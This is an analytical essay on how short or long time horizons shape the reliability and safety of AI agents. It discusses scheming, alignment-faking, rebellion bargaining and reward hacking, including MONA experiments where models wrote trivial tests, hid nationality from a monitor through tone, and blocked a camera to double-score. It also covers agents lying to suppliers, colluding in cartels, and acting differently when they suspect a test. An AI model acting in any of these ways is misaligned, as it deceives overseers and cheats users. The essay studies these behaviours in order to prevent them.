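Such plans usually require the agent to give something up at the start. Suppose the agent that sells circuit boards spends $500 of this week's takings on servers where it could run copies of itself beyond its owner's reach. Its balance on Friday is $500 lower, and the servers bring in nothing until much later. *Scheming AIs* describes a similar trade-off during training, which it calls scheming, in which a model with goals its developers didn't intend performs well so that it can gain power later. In 2023 it estimated a probability of about 25% that a goal-directed model would scheme if it were somewhat more capable than people,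 understood its own situation and had been trained by standard methods on long real-world tasks.

An agent that gives no weight to the later benefit has no reason to accept the cost. If the seller's objective ends on Friday, the servers are just a $500 loss. The seller skips Monday's delivery because it doesn't care what happens after Friday, and for the same reason it has no interest in escaping.

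Impatience alone doesn't make an agent safe when the potential gain is large. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 per year values $1 trillion in ten years at nearly $1 billion today, so even a one-in-a-million chance of it is worth nearly $1,000. The safety argument holds only if the agent's objective has a fixed end or its discount factor is very close to 0.

*Open Problems in Myopia*, an essay by Hubinger and a co-author, illustrates the trade-off with a button. Pressing it earns the agent 1 point in this episode but loses it 10 points in the next. An agent that refrains gives up reward now for more reward later, as a deceptive model does in training, so the essay's goal is an agent that reliably presses the button. An agent that discounts future reward will press it only if its discount factor is below 0.1 per episode.

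But an honest seller also gives up a small gain now to avoid a bigger loss later. The parts seller needed a δ of at least 2/3 to keep supplying good parts, and an agent that patient would never press the button. This restraint would worry a safety researcher even though it would please a buyer.

### Myopic agents that plan ahead anyway

Even an agent with a discount factor of zero, which cares only about the present episode, might not press the button. Suppose it knows that the agents in all the other episodes reason the same way. If they all press, each gains 1 point and loses 10 from its predecessor's press, for a total of −9, whereas if none of them press, each gets 0. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of what the others choose will therefore not press.

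Uncertainty about the date can have the same effect. In another version, a press takes 10 points from every agent after episode 1,000. An agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is already past that point does better by not pressing. A model that can't tell whether it is in training or in use faces a similar calculation, and so might deceive its overseers.

Hubinger also points out that a short horizon doesn't determine what an agent wants. An agent that cares only about the present moment could still have the single goal of not pressing the button.

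The essay suggests research into a deliberately "dumb" decision theory. An agent that followed it would always defect against copies of itself, would be unable to commit itself in advance, and would try to cheat on any bargain it had reached purely by reasoning about another agent, without communicating. The essay is about copies and hypothetical agents rather than commerce, but a buyer can't rely on the word of an agent that is unable to commit itself, and would need something outside the agent to enforce the deal.

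All of this assumes that developers can produce a myopic agent. Short training episodes don't guarantee one, because training may still reward planning beyond them. Carlsmith gives the example of language models, which learn by predicting the next word or word fragment. With the usual architecture, training also rewards the model for preparing for later predictions, even though it would be natural to call each prediction an episode.

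Selection between agents can also lengthen the horizon. Carlsmith imagines a developer who has 1,000 agents play 100 games of StarCraft each, then keeps the one that did best in the last game. This favors an agent that sacrifices earlier games to win the last one, even if the training within each game ignores the others. Similarly, a firm might run ten sales agents for a quarter and keep the one with the highest balance. Even if each agent's instructions cover a single day, this favors agents that plan for the whole quarter. Carlsmith notes that such selection may be much weaker than the direct pressure of training, so its effect on a real agent could be small.

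### Work that takes longer than an episode

Businesses that deploy agents want results that take months or years. Carlsmith expects strong incentives to train models for goals such as a company's profit over the next year. Ordinary safety training also encourages longer horizons, since a developer wants a model to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for a decade.

Training on year-long episodes would be slow, because a developer would have to wait a year for the result of each one. Month-long episodes are more practical, and training on them would still give the model no direct reason to care about anything after the month. Carlsmith nevertheless suspects that a model trained this way is more likely to develop goals with no time limit than one trained on five-minute episodes, partly because it gets more practice at reasoning about distant consequences. He admits that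 this suspicion rests partly on a hazy intuition.

A month is also long enough to do serious harm. A model that wants only its reward for the month has reason to join an attempt to seize control of the reward process if the attempt would succeed before the month ends. Commercial harm can take much less time. The agent that sent $12,350 of unsolicited invoices in Bottleneck Labs' trial had only 72 hours.

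Another approach is to keep the episodes short but reward the model for behavior that seems likely to produce good results later. If this works, the developer has deliberately given the model a beyond-episode goal. But the developer has to judge the behavior by its forecast results. Carlsmith gives the example of a model whose decisions look good for the company over three years but may also do a lot of damage to outsiders. Feedback based on actual results could distinguish a model that avoids such damage from one that doesn't, but feedback based on a forecast might reward both.

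Leaving the long-term thinking to people may be safer. In Carlsmith's example, an owner wants to make a billion dollars, legally and ethically, by the end of next year but doesn't know how. The AI cares only about the owner's immediate rating of the next steps it proposes. If the owner can recognize good steps but not invent them, the AI's best way to earn a high rating is to propose steps that lead to the billion dollars.

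This depends on the owner judging plans well. An owner who rewards plans for being persuasive will get persuasive plans that may not work. Carlsmith also accepts that some tasks may be too hard for people to check, that someone could turn a capable short-sighted agent into a long-term planner fairly easily, and that competitors may do better by training long-term planners directly. The last looks like the most serious problem for firms, which would pay for the extra caution while their rivals did not.

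### Training one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, made a training method out of this division of labor. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose the action that maximizes its immediate reward plus the discounted sum of all the rewards expected afterwards. Under MONA, it maximizes only

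immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer has to make this estimate without looking at what the action actually led to.

Shipping an order costs the circuit board seller $700 now, so an agent trained only on immediate profit wouldn't ship it. If the overseer thinks keeping the customer is worth $1,000, shipping scores −700 + 1,000 = 300, and the agent learns to ship even though its objective doesn't include later orders. Renting the secret servers scores −500 plus the overseer's approval, which would probably be low for a purchase with no obvious purpose.

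The method is meant to prevent strategies that need at least two steps and earn a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both.

In one setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivially easy tests, which made the code easy to write. Its measured reward was high, but the code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

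In another experiment, the model reviewed invented loan applications. The applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The model had to rewrite each application without the nationality while a monitor watched, then decide from the rewritten version alone. After ordinary training, it encoded the nationality in its tone. It described the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh, then rejected the English applicant. The MONA model did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and its decisions stayed the same when the researchers changed the nationality.

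The last setting was a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in, so an agent that first obstructs the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original study's data that a neural network trained in the ordinary way cheated like this 91.5% of the time, while one trained with MONA never did.

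These are good results for the narrow problem of multi-step cheating. MONA doesn't prevent misconduct that takes only one step, unless the overseer recognizes it. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 got cheaper soda by naming a false price to a supplier, a lie that takes only one email. MONA also removes only the incentive that comes from this training, and a model might already have picked up long-term goals elsewhere.

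The safety gain depends on the overseer judging actions without knowing their outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues instead based approval on what happened after a frozen copy of the model finished the loan review, the model being trained cheated again. It learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summary. A business would find this restriction painful, because its records of which customers came back are the most obvious evidence of which actions were worthwhile. If it used those records to score the agent's earlier actions, it would move back towards ordinary training.

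The agent also can't learn a strategy that is excellent for reasons the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have found move 37, with which the program AlphaGo surprised expert Go players in 2016. Partly for this reason, in January 2025 they advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of the time, which they considered too weak to do much damage.

The agent in the original grid study had a nearly ideal overseer. Heath replaced it with a learned one, as a company would probably have to do. The best version never cheated, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% in the original study. Heath trained that version for 1,536 steps, while the original study used about a million. The low success rate therefore doesn't show that learned overseers train agents poorly. The agent had barely learned the task, so it also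 hadn't had much opportunity to learn to cheat.

### Patience also supports cartels

Short horizons could also protect customers from price fixing. Suppose *n* equal sellers agree on a high price and share a total profit of π in each period. Each seller's share is π/*n*, which is worth (π/*n*)/(1−δ) if the agreement lasts forever. A seller that undercuts the others slightly takes the whole of π once, after which a price war destroys everyone's profit. The agreement therefore holds only if

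(π/*n*)/(1−δ) ≥ π, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, derives this condition. The threshold is 1/2 for two sellers, 2/3 for three and 0.9 for ten. The condition applies whether the sellers negotiate the price or arrive at it without communicating.

A cartel of three sellers has the same threshold as the parts seller deciding whether to send junk, because cheating brings in three periods' profit at once in both cases. So no choice of horizon would keep that seller honest towards its buyers and also stop it from joining the cartel.

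The condition holds when each seller's effective horizon, 1/(1−δ), is at least as many periods as there are sellers. If sellers change their prices every day, a period is a day, so three of them can collude if each has an effective horizon of at least three days. An agent that halves the value of money with every year of delay still has a daily discount factor of 0.998, which by this formula is enough for a cartel of 500.

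To break up a three-seller cartel that reprices daily, an owner or regulator would have to push each agent's daily discount factor below 2/3. Such an agent would value a dollar next week at less than 6 cents, so it would break almost any promise whose penalty took a week to arrive. Fighting cartels by shortening horizons therefore sacrifices much of the agents' reliability. Ivaldi and colleagues identify conditions that make collusion harder however patient the sellers are, such as more competitors, easier entry and prices that rivals can't readily see. None of these requires making the agents untrustworthy.

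Patience doesn't make collusion inevitable either. In Andon Labs' vending simulations, some models formed cartels and others with the same deadline refused.

### Paying an AI to cooperate

Safety also loses something when an AI doesn't care about the future, because developers might otherwise be able to pay a model with unintended goals to cooperate. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* lists things a developer might buy, including information about the model's real goals, full effort on tests of its abilities, safety research and help with monitoring other models. The payment could be computing time, or money for causes that the model favors, with enough oversight to stop the model from using it to gain power.

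A model too weak to take over might well accept an offer of a modest reward from people. It can expect its developers to replace it soon with a more capable model whose goals may differ from its own, so the reward could be the best result available to it.

The developer would often prefer to pay the model only after checking what it is paying for. It can quickly check a confession that points to a flaw the model planted in software, but it may take years to find out whether safety research was sound or whether the model was quietly sabotaging its work. A foundation could hold the model's money until someone can check.

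That arrangement works only if the model values money that will arrive later. A promise of $1,000 in ten years is worth about $349 today to a model with an annual discount factor of 0.9, and about $1 to a model with a factor of 0.5. A promise of any amount in ten years is worth nothing to a model whose objective ends this year.

A longer horizon makes an AI easier to pay, but it also makes rebellion more attractive. Suppose a rebellion would take a year to benefit an AI, and each AI cares only about what happens up to a fixed date.

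| AI's objective ends after | Could gain from rebelling | Values a payment in one month | Values a payment in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | no | no | no |
| Six months | no | yes | no |
| Three years | yes | yes | no |
| Fifty years | yes | yes | yes |

A slow payment scheme works worst with the three-year AI, because it has a reason to rebel and no reason to wait for its reward. The six-month AI has no reason to rebel and will still work for pay. With either AI, the developer does better to complete the deal within a month.

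A quick deal also requires less of the AI. A confession takes one conversation, so a developer can get one through a deal even if the model will have forgotten the agreement by the next day or its other copies would have refused. Lasting good behavior is much harder to secure this way, because every copy has to keep the agreement for years and the developer may not notice if one of them doesn't.

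Some deals will fail because no terms are acceptable to both sides. The AI may want something that a single company has no right to give, such as a share of humanity's future. A model that is already easy to supervise may have too little to offer. If models improve quickly, there might be only a very short period when they are worth paying but can't yet take over.

### Small payments for cautious AIs

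An AI with long-term goals can be very expensive to satisfy. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers an AI that wants as many resources as possible and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. To persuade it not to rebel, people would have to offer it more than half of all resources. If the AI thought there was only a 51% chance that they would pay, the offer would have to rise to 98%.

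Forethought therefore proposes training AIs to be averse to risk, so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before. An AI like this would take a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The suggested ideal gives wealth *w* a utility of

u(*w*) = 1 − e^(−α*w*),

where a higher α means more aversion to risk. With α at 0.01, $500 already provides more than 99% of the utility that the whole universe would. The AI's attitude to any given gamble doesn't depend on how rich it already is, so paying it won't make it bolder.

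Suppose the AI gets nothing if its rebellion fails or if people break their promise. It will cooperate if the chance of payment times the utility of the payment is greater than the chance that the rebellion succeeds. If the rebellion has a 50% chance of success, Forethought calculates that an offer of about $394 is enough to get cooperation from an AI that thinks it has a 51% chance of being paid. The other rows use the same formula.

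| AI's estimate of the chance that people will pay | Smallest offer that prevents rebellion |
|---|---|
| 100% | $70 |
| 90% | $82 |
| 75% | $110 |
| 60% | $180 |
| 51% | $394 |
| 50% or less | no offer is enough |

Trust matters far more here than money. The scheme can't restrain an AI that is almost sure of winning, because the AI would have to be even surer that people would pay. Forethought accepts this limit and hopes that earlier, less confident AIs would help make later ones safe.

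The $394 is a present value, so the daily wage depends on how heavily the AI discounts future pay. Forethought gets about 10 cents a day by assuming a discount rate of 10% a year. At a yearly discount factor of 0.5, the wage would be about 75 cents, and at a *daily* factor of 0.5 it would be $197. An AI that counted only today's results would need the full $394 today, if rebelling could gain it anything before the day ended.

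The proposal leaves a lot of room for error in how cautious the AI is. If α were 10,000 times smaller, the required offer would be $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which a developer might gladly pay for the work of an extremely capable AI. But an AI that is too cautious may prefer stealing a small, nearly certain sum to cooperating for a larger, less certain one. Suppose it can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it. At an α of 0.01 it cooperates, but above about 0.07 it steals.

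That problem is more serious for a trading partner than for an agent that might try to take over. Suppose the seller's agent treats the money it receives as its own, and can choose between a 99% chance of keeping $700 by not shipping the boards and a 90% chance of earning $1,000 from later orders if it ships them. An agent that cared only about the average result would ship. At an α of 0.01, the agent would keep the $700, because that option is safer and the sum already gives it nearly all the utility it can get. So the training that discourages rebellion could also make the agent more willing to commit small, safe thefts. The owner would have to ensure that the agent's own wealth depended on its wage and not on the firm's cash.

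Forethought presents an argument without an experiment, and suggests that companies start by measuring how risk-averse their models already are. If a developer fine-tunes a model to have a particular attitude to risk, as Buchanan and Foster did, that attitude might not persist when the model has a real opportunity to seize power.

### Would the people pay?

Once a model has confessed in return for a promise, the developer already has what it wanted and could break that promise. The model can't sue, because the law doesn't recognize it as a party to a contract, and it can't threaten to deal with someone else if the developer has already shut it down. The developer's horizon therefore matters as much as the model's, since a company that might go bankrupt next year may be unable to keep a ten-year promise.

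A developer's promise to pay an AI is more credible when the sum is small. Forethought points out that a few hundred dollars costs a developer almost nothing, so the developer can build a long public record of paying. It would then have a reason to protect that record, since later models could use it to decide whether to accept an offer.

A model may also doubt that the offer is real. Developers control its memory and everything it sees, and they regularly test it with invented situations. As Redwood Research observes, a model offered money for evidence of its own misalignment could reasonably suspect that the offer is another test, in which it would give itself away and receive nothing. These tests help developers catch dangerous models, but they also make it harder to bargain with those models.

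Redwood Research suggests that companies stop inventing situations that resemble real deals but keep running other tests, such as false opportunities to seize power. Researchers would have to give up some experiments on how models respond to such deals. A company could also choose a phrase and promise never to lie to a model in a conversation that contains it. It would have to remove the phrase from outsiders' messages so that they couldn't use it to deceive the model.

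The remaining suggestion is to compensate any model that harms its own interests by helping people, especially if someone deceived it. The company would save the model and its records, then decide on a fair amount once it could better investigate what had happened. This could reassure a model with long-term goals even if it doubted what it was told. It would not reassure a model whose objective ends with the session, because that model needs to know before then whether the offer is genuine.

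The special phrase could help that model only if it believes the company keeps the rule. Redwood Research knows of no cryptographic check that a language model could carry out without external tools, and the company controls those tools.

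## How can a short-horizon agent be made reliable?

Most ways of making a short-horizon agent reliable either make the consequences of a breach arrive within its horizon or impose them on someone with a longer horizon. The exception is to use an agent that keeps its promises whatever the consequences. This is the best remedy if a buyer can find such an agent, but it is also the hardest to verify.

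### Paying on delivery, or in pieces

If both sides perform at the same instant, neither has to trust the other. Software can swap a digital file for a payment so that either both change hands or neither does, but it can't do that with physical goods such as circuit boards. The nearest substitute is escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money and releases it when the goods arrive. *Tempting the Agent* describes ERC-8183, a draft standard from February 2026 for jobs on the Ethereum blockchain. The client funds a task, the provider submits the work, and an evaluator decides whether the money goes to the provider or back to the client.

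With escrow, the evaluator's accuracy matters more than the seller's patience. In the weekly example, a part sells for 30 and costs 20 to supply, so an honest seller earns 10. A seller who ships junk earns 30 if the evaluator passes it and nothing otherwise. The evaluator therefore has to catch at least two-thirds of the junk to keep cheating from being more profitable, however patient the seller is. Escrow does little about boards that pass inspection and fail three months later.

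The payment has to arrive within the agent's horizon too. If the circuit-board seller's objective ends on Friday and escrow pays out on Monday, the agent would spend $700 to fill the order and receive nothing by Friday. It will turn the order down, so the buyer keeps the $1,000 but gets no boards. Releasing the money on Thursday, when the boards ship, would solve that problem, but the evaluator could then confirm only that a box had shipped.

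Splitting the order into instalments limits how much the buyer can lose. Suppose the buyer pays in ten instalments of $100, each in advance for boards that cost $70 to supply. A seller that takes an instalment and sends nothing saves $70 but loses $30 of profit on every remaining instalment. It will therefore deliver the first seven batches, because at least three instalments remain after each, and stop at the eighth. If the last three instalments go through escrow instead, the seller has a reason to deliver all ten batches, and the buyer never has more than $100 at risk. This works only if the seller's horizon covers the whole schedule and the seller doesn't discount later profits much.

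### Bonds

A bond replaces the future business that a short-horizon agent doesn't value. The agent deposits money with a third party and loses it if it breaks the deal. If a breach gains the agent *g*, the third party detects it with probability *p* and settles the bond *k* periods later, the bond *B* deters a breach when

*p* × δ^*k* × *B* ≥ *g*, or *B* ≥ *g* / (*p*δ^*k*).

In the weekly example, the agent gains 20 by sending junk. If the third party catches 80% of breaches and settles at once, the bond has to be at least 25 to deter this. If it settles two weeks later and δ is 0.5, the bond has to be at least 100. If it settles after the agent's episode ends, no bond is large enough, because the agent gives no weight to getting the money back.

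Bonds also cost honest agents money, because their deposit is locked up until the bond settles. The figures in the table are for a deposit that earns no interest.

| Agent's δ | Bond needed, settled at once | Bond needed, settled after two weeks | What two weeks' lock-up costs an honest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 25 | 27.70 | 2.70 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 39.06 | 14.06 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 100 | 75 |

An honest sale earns only 10, so the two less patient agents would refuse to post the bond. Faster settlement therefore helps much more than a larger deposit. A platform could take the bond on the day a buyer complains and return it if the complaint fails, although this would let buyers blackmail honest sellers. If sellers wrongly lost their bond on one honest delivery in ten, the bond would have to rise to 28.57, and honest sellers would lose an average of 2.86 per sale.

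*Tempting the Agent* calculates how large a bond has to be when nothing else restrains the agent. In its baseline case, an agent can steal 70% of the money it handles, earns 6% in fees, and pays a fixed cost to start again after a theft. If locking up the bond costs 2.5% of its value per period, a bond of about 60% of the money handled is enough that even the busiest agent has no immediate gain from stealing. The model assumes that the platform seizes the bond in the same period as the theft. A short-horizon agent requires a penalty that immediate, which a slow dispute process can't provide. The model also predicts that larger bonds make honest agents put less effort into quality, because they earn less from each sale.

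An owner can post the bond that its agent is reluctant to post. But forfeiting the bond must then reduce the agent's own score, or the agent will ignore the loss.

### Adding the future to the final score

An owner can change the objective by giving it a terminal value. Suppose the Friday ranking counts the buyer's $1,000 but subtracts a charge for any order that isn't packed and ready to ship. If the charge equals the $1,000 refund, an agent that spends $700 preparing the boards finishes $300 ahead, and one that does nothing finishes with zero. If the charge is only $600, doing nothing leaves $400 and is the better choice. The charge has to exceed what the agent saves by neglecting the order.

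A short-horizon agent can be given a terminal value, which is an estimate of what the situation at its deadline will be worth afterward. If that estimate were perfect, an agent that doesn't discount future rewards would make the same choices as one with no deadline. This is a standard result in dynamic programming, the mathematics of decisions made in stages. But somebody has to make the estimate, and a customer's goodwill is much harder to value than unfilled orders are to count. If the owner has valued a customer at $2, the agent will skip a $3 refund that would keep them, even if the customer is worth more.

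The agent can also inflate the estimate. If the owner adds $50 for each tenth of a star in the customer rating, the agent gains by buying fake reviews whenever raising the rating by a tenth of a star costs less than $50. If the owner values stock at what the agent paid for it, unsellable drinks still count at their full purchase price. Charges based on other people's records, such as a payment company's list of open disputes, are harder to manipulate.

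A buyer usually can't see the terminal value an owner has set for its agent, and an owner that wants high cash takings may set a low penalty for broken promises. By contrast, a buyer can check that a bond exists before paying. A terminal value also doesn't make the agent more patient within the episode, so an agent with a weekly discount factor of 0.5 would still sell junk in week 1 if the penalty came in week 20.

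### Endings that the agent can't predict

If the trade ends at random, the agent never knows which week is the last, so there is no week in which it can safely cheat. Suppose the weekly trade has a 5% chance of stopping after each week, instead of always stopping after week 20. It still lasts 20 weeks on average, but an agent that doesn't otherwise discount the future now has a δ of 0.95 every week. That is above the threshold of 2/3, so the agent delivers even in the week that turns out to be the last.

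The same change makes an impatient agent slightly worse. With a discount factor of 0.6, its δ falls to 0.57 and it cheats from the start. A random end also doesn't protect an unusually large order, because even a patient agent may gain by cheating on it.

Drawing a date at random is more dependable than hiding a fixed one, which the agent may guess. An owner who needs quarterly accounts could still rank the agent on its position on a randomly chosen day. If the business ends at a random time, some customers will have paid for goods that haven't arrived, and someone else will have to deliver the goods or refund the money.

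### Names that outlive the agent

The party with a long-term stake in a short-horizon agent's reliability is usually its owner. A firm can keep its reputation for decades while replacing its agents every few months. Economists have studied the same arrangement among people who retire or sell their businesses.

In *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (Kreps, 1990), a reputation belongs to a trade name rather than a person. A short-lived seller buys the name, uses it for one period, and can resell it for the same price if it hasn't abused the name. In the weekly example, a seller who owns the name for one week gains 20 by sending junk. But if its successors discount by 5% a week, the name's profit of 10 a week makes it worth about 200. The seller therefore behaves well even if it doesn't care what happens after the sale, because the resale price gives it the value of the name's future profits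 within its own horizon. This requires the sale to close before that horizon ends and the next buyer to be able to find out about any junk before buying.

Customers also need to know who is using the name. In Steven Tadelis's 1999 paper on names as tradeable assets, customers can't see when a name is sold, so bad sellers buy good names too, and a clean history becomes weaker evidence of a good seller. An owner who replaces the model behind a well-rated account creates the same problem without selling the account. Hadfield and Koh ask whether AI agents should be able to trade their records at all. A registry that allowed such trades could at least publish each transfer and each change of model.

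Relaunching a name with a new model may encourage cheating. Business Record's *University Research*, a news report on laboratory experiments, quotes the researcher Rietz's finding that a chance to reform a reputation "increases the chances you'd cheat". An owner has that chance after every scandal if they can blame the old model and announce a new one. In the experiments, firms with separate owners and managers also resisted short-term temptation better than firms run by their owners. This is mildly encouraging for firms run by agents, although the managers in the experiments were people.

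Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, showed that a long-lived organisation can also keep short-lived members cooperating without selling its name, if their terms overlap. Suppose a firm runs ten agents for ten weeks each and replaces one every week. An agent that works loses 3 and produces 10, which all ten split equally. The others accept that each agent slacks off in its final week, but if any agent slacks earlier, everyone stops working. An agent in its ninth week would gain 2 by slacking but lose the 9 it would have received from the others' work the following week, so it works. Nine of the ten agents are therefore working at any time.

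Cremer's theory suggests giving the hardest tasks to the newest members, who have the most to lose. It also gives owners a reason to stagger their agents' scoring dates instead of scoring them all on the last day of the quarter. However, Xu and Potters (2018) studied two-person groups and found at best weak evidence that replacing members one at a time, rather than both together, increases cooperation. Newcomers did respond to the group's history, but not enough to make much difference. The theoretical result is also fragile, since Messner and Polborn (2003), in *Cooperation in Stochastic OLG games*, found that even very small random changes in the cost of cooperating affect when cooperation can last.

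### Who has to honor the agent's contract?

A buyer doesn't need a long-horizon agent if a court will make the agent's owner pay for its failures. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, two parties' software can form a contract that binds those parties even if no person reviewed the terms. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

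Hadfield and Koh explain that conventional agency rules make a principal (here, the agent's owner) liable only for acts within the agent's actual or apparent authority, and that few legal regimes hold anyone liable for what they couldn't foresee or control. Those limits are hard to apply to an agent whose only instruction is to make $1 million. Hadfield and Koh think new rules may be necessary, and one option is to require every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a person or firm that is responsible for all its actions.

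Even when liability is clear, it affects the agent only through its owner. Suppose each undelivered order saves the owner $700 and leads to a $1,000 judgment if the buyer sues. If fewer than 70% of buyers sue, the owner profits from the agent's failures and has no financial reason to fix it. Liability protects small orders least, because suing over them isn't worth the trouble. It also has little effect if the owner is a company with no assets to pay a judgment.

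Hadfield and Koh also discuss giving agents legal personhood, under which an agent could be sued in its own name and would need assets that a court could seize. For a short-horizon agent, those assets would work like a bond that pays out only after a court judgment, and the rules would have to stop the agent from spending them before then.

### Cheap identities

Reputation protects buyers only if sellers can't easily abandon a bad one. When sellers can easily take a new name, buyers have to treat every newcomer badly for a while. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, a 2001 paper by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, calls this "paying dues".

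In the weekly example, suppose a newcomer must trade for several weeks at no profit, as its dues, before it can earn the usual 10. An established agent with a δ of 0.855 has a position worth about 69. If it cheats, it collects 30 and can regain that position by paying its dues again. Three weeks of dues are just enough to deter it, but they reduce the value of entering the market from 69 to 43 for every honest newcomer. An agent with a δ of 0.57 would cheat however long its dues lasted, because its established position is worth only 23, less than the 30 it collects by cheating.

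A good reputation can make an impatient agent more dangerous. Customers trust it with more money, which raises both its future income and the amount it could steal today. *Tempting the Agent* compares the two effects when ratings change slowly and there is no bond. With the paper's baseline figures, a better rating strengthens the incentive to stay honest only if the agent's discount factor is above about 0.91. Below that, the temptation to steal grows with the rating, so a marketplace that sends the most business to the best-rated sellers would increase its own risk.

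Several proposals would give agents lasting identities. ERC-8004, an Ethereum proposal from August 2025, sets up public registries for agents' identities, customer feedback and outside checks on their work. *Tempting the Agent* points out that this gives an agent a persistent identity on the blockchain without tying it to an accountable person. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests digital credentials that work like licences and certificates. *The Agent Economy* adds negative credentials, which are signed records of misbehaviour.

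A negative credential has little effect on an agent that can discard the identity attached to it. Positive credentials avoid this problem because an agent wants to keep them. *The Agent Economy* also proposes letting an agent pledge its reputation as collateral, but a lender can't resell a damaged reputation, and an agent near the end of its episode loses nothing it values when its reputation is damaged.

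*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) goes furthest. It proposes that a market admit an agent only after linking the agent's cryptographic identity to its owner's verified legal identity, with the same rule for any agents it creates. The market could then freeze a misbehaving agent's deposit within moments and pay it to the victim if an independent AI overseer confirmed malice or negligence. The deposit allows a quick penalty, and the verified identity lets a reputation build over time, but the scheme excludes anonymous owners and gives the overseer a great deal of power. An owner could also start again with a new account unless the market checks that no one person holds several.

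Registries need accurate records as well as lasting names. In the donation experiment, the models classed as reasoning models stopped giving when agents could no longer read messages about each other. Hadfield and Koh describe a 2025 result by Pei on communities whose members can tamper with their own records. In these communities, cooperation always breaks down if members are long-lived but can sometimes survive if their lives are of medium length, so the records need protecting even when agents have long horizons. Hadfield and Koh also ask whether one accidental breach should exclude an agent forever, since a permanent ban punishes incompetence as harshly as theft.

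### Contracts and guarantees tested in 2026

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, propose a formal contract that fixes an agent's inputs, outputs, tools, budget, time limit, success criteria and grounds for termination. Their motivating case is two agents that asked each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. In their largest experiment, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another reviewed it. With a budget and at most three rounds, the agents used 90% fewer tokens than agents with no budget and up to six rounds. They solved 53% of the problems, compared with 60% for the agents with no budget, a difference that could be due to chance. In another experiment, three agents researched 50 topics. The budgets allocated to them never exceeded the total, and the system stopped one agent that had exceeded its share.

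These contracts protect an owner from waste, which is mainly a problem of competence. No agent in the experiments owed anything to an outsider or could gain by breaking a promise. The time limit might make a trading agent less reliable, because it creates a fixed end. An owner who used such a contract for a selling agent would need to include unfilled orders in the contract's success criteria and pass them to another agent when time ran out.

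*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes an Agentic Risk Standard, based on methods from finance, that puts an agent's fee in escrow. When the agent must also handle the client's money before anyone can check the result, an underwriter can insure that money for a premium and demand collateral from the agent's provider. For example, a client gives an agent $10 to exchange into Canadian dollars. The agent's $2 fee is held in escrow, the client pays a 20-cent premium, and the provider deposits $1 as collateral.

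A simulation of 5,000 such jobs used an illustrative average failure rate of 15%. When the underwriter charged exactly its expected loss, 45% of clients bought cover and clients' average losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter went broke. Adding 10% to the premium made it solvent. Doubling the premium cut the share of clients with cover to 13% and the reduction in losses to 24%. An underwriter that failed to recognise any risky job lost almost 50 times as much as one with perfect estimates, although its low prices made it very popular.

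The simulation shows how compensation might work, but it can't show whether collateral makes agents behave better, because each job failed at random, at a rate that didn't depend on how much the provider had at stake. Collateral reduced failures by 12–23%, depending on the premium, but only because some risky jobs didn't go ahead. A real short-horizon agent might take more care with a deposit at stake, or less if it knew the client was insured. But insurance pays whether the agent was unwilling, incompetent or dishonest, so the client doesn't have to find out which.

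### Honesty as a constraint

All these remedies make breaking a promise less profitable. An agent could instead treat its promises as limits on what it may do, and maximise its score only within those limits. Such an agent would keep its promises regardless of its time horizon.

To be a reliable seller, a short-horizon agent has to keep its promises as well as make them sincerely. A truthful agent that expected to stop caring about an order on Friday would tell the buyer so or refuse the order, which would spare the buyer a loss but produce no trade. An agent could also promise sincerely on Monday and find on Thursday that breaking the promise had become profitable.

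An agent constrained to keep its promises will deliver at a loss if prices move against it, and a cunning buyer may trap it in a bad contract. The constraint also needs exceptions, since the agent shouldn't honor a price-fixing agreement, for example. But the agent can try to use any exception to get out of a promise that has become expensive to keep.

An agent that keeps its promises on principle behaves the same as one that keeps them only to avoid being caught, as long as getting caught is likely. An experimenter can tell them apart by giving an agent a promise it would gain 20 by breaking, and varying the chance that it is caught and loses 50.

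| Agent | Certain penalty before the deadline | 10% chance of the penalty | Certain penalty after the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears the penalty | Performs | Breaches | Breaches |
| Keeps promises as a rule | Performs | Performs | Performs |
| Means to perform but makes mistakes | Sometimes fails | Fails about as often | Fails about as often |

The experimenter should also raise the gain from 20 to 20,000, because a weak preference for honesty could look like a firm rule when little is at stake. An agent's recorded reasoning can help when it mentions the deadline, as Claude Fable 5's did when it skipped a refund, but the lack of any mention is only weak evidence that the deadline had no effect.

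The hardest case to exclude is an agent that suspects a test. It may assume that someone is watching, whatever the prompt says, and keep its agreements in every condition because it fears being caught. Researchers could look for the model's internal representation of being tested, weaken it as Rios-Sialer and colleagues altered time preference, and see whether the agent starts to breach. A real trading platform could also provide evidence by announcing that it would stop checking certain orders and later checking them anyway, though this would work only a few times before sellers stopped believing the announcement.

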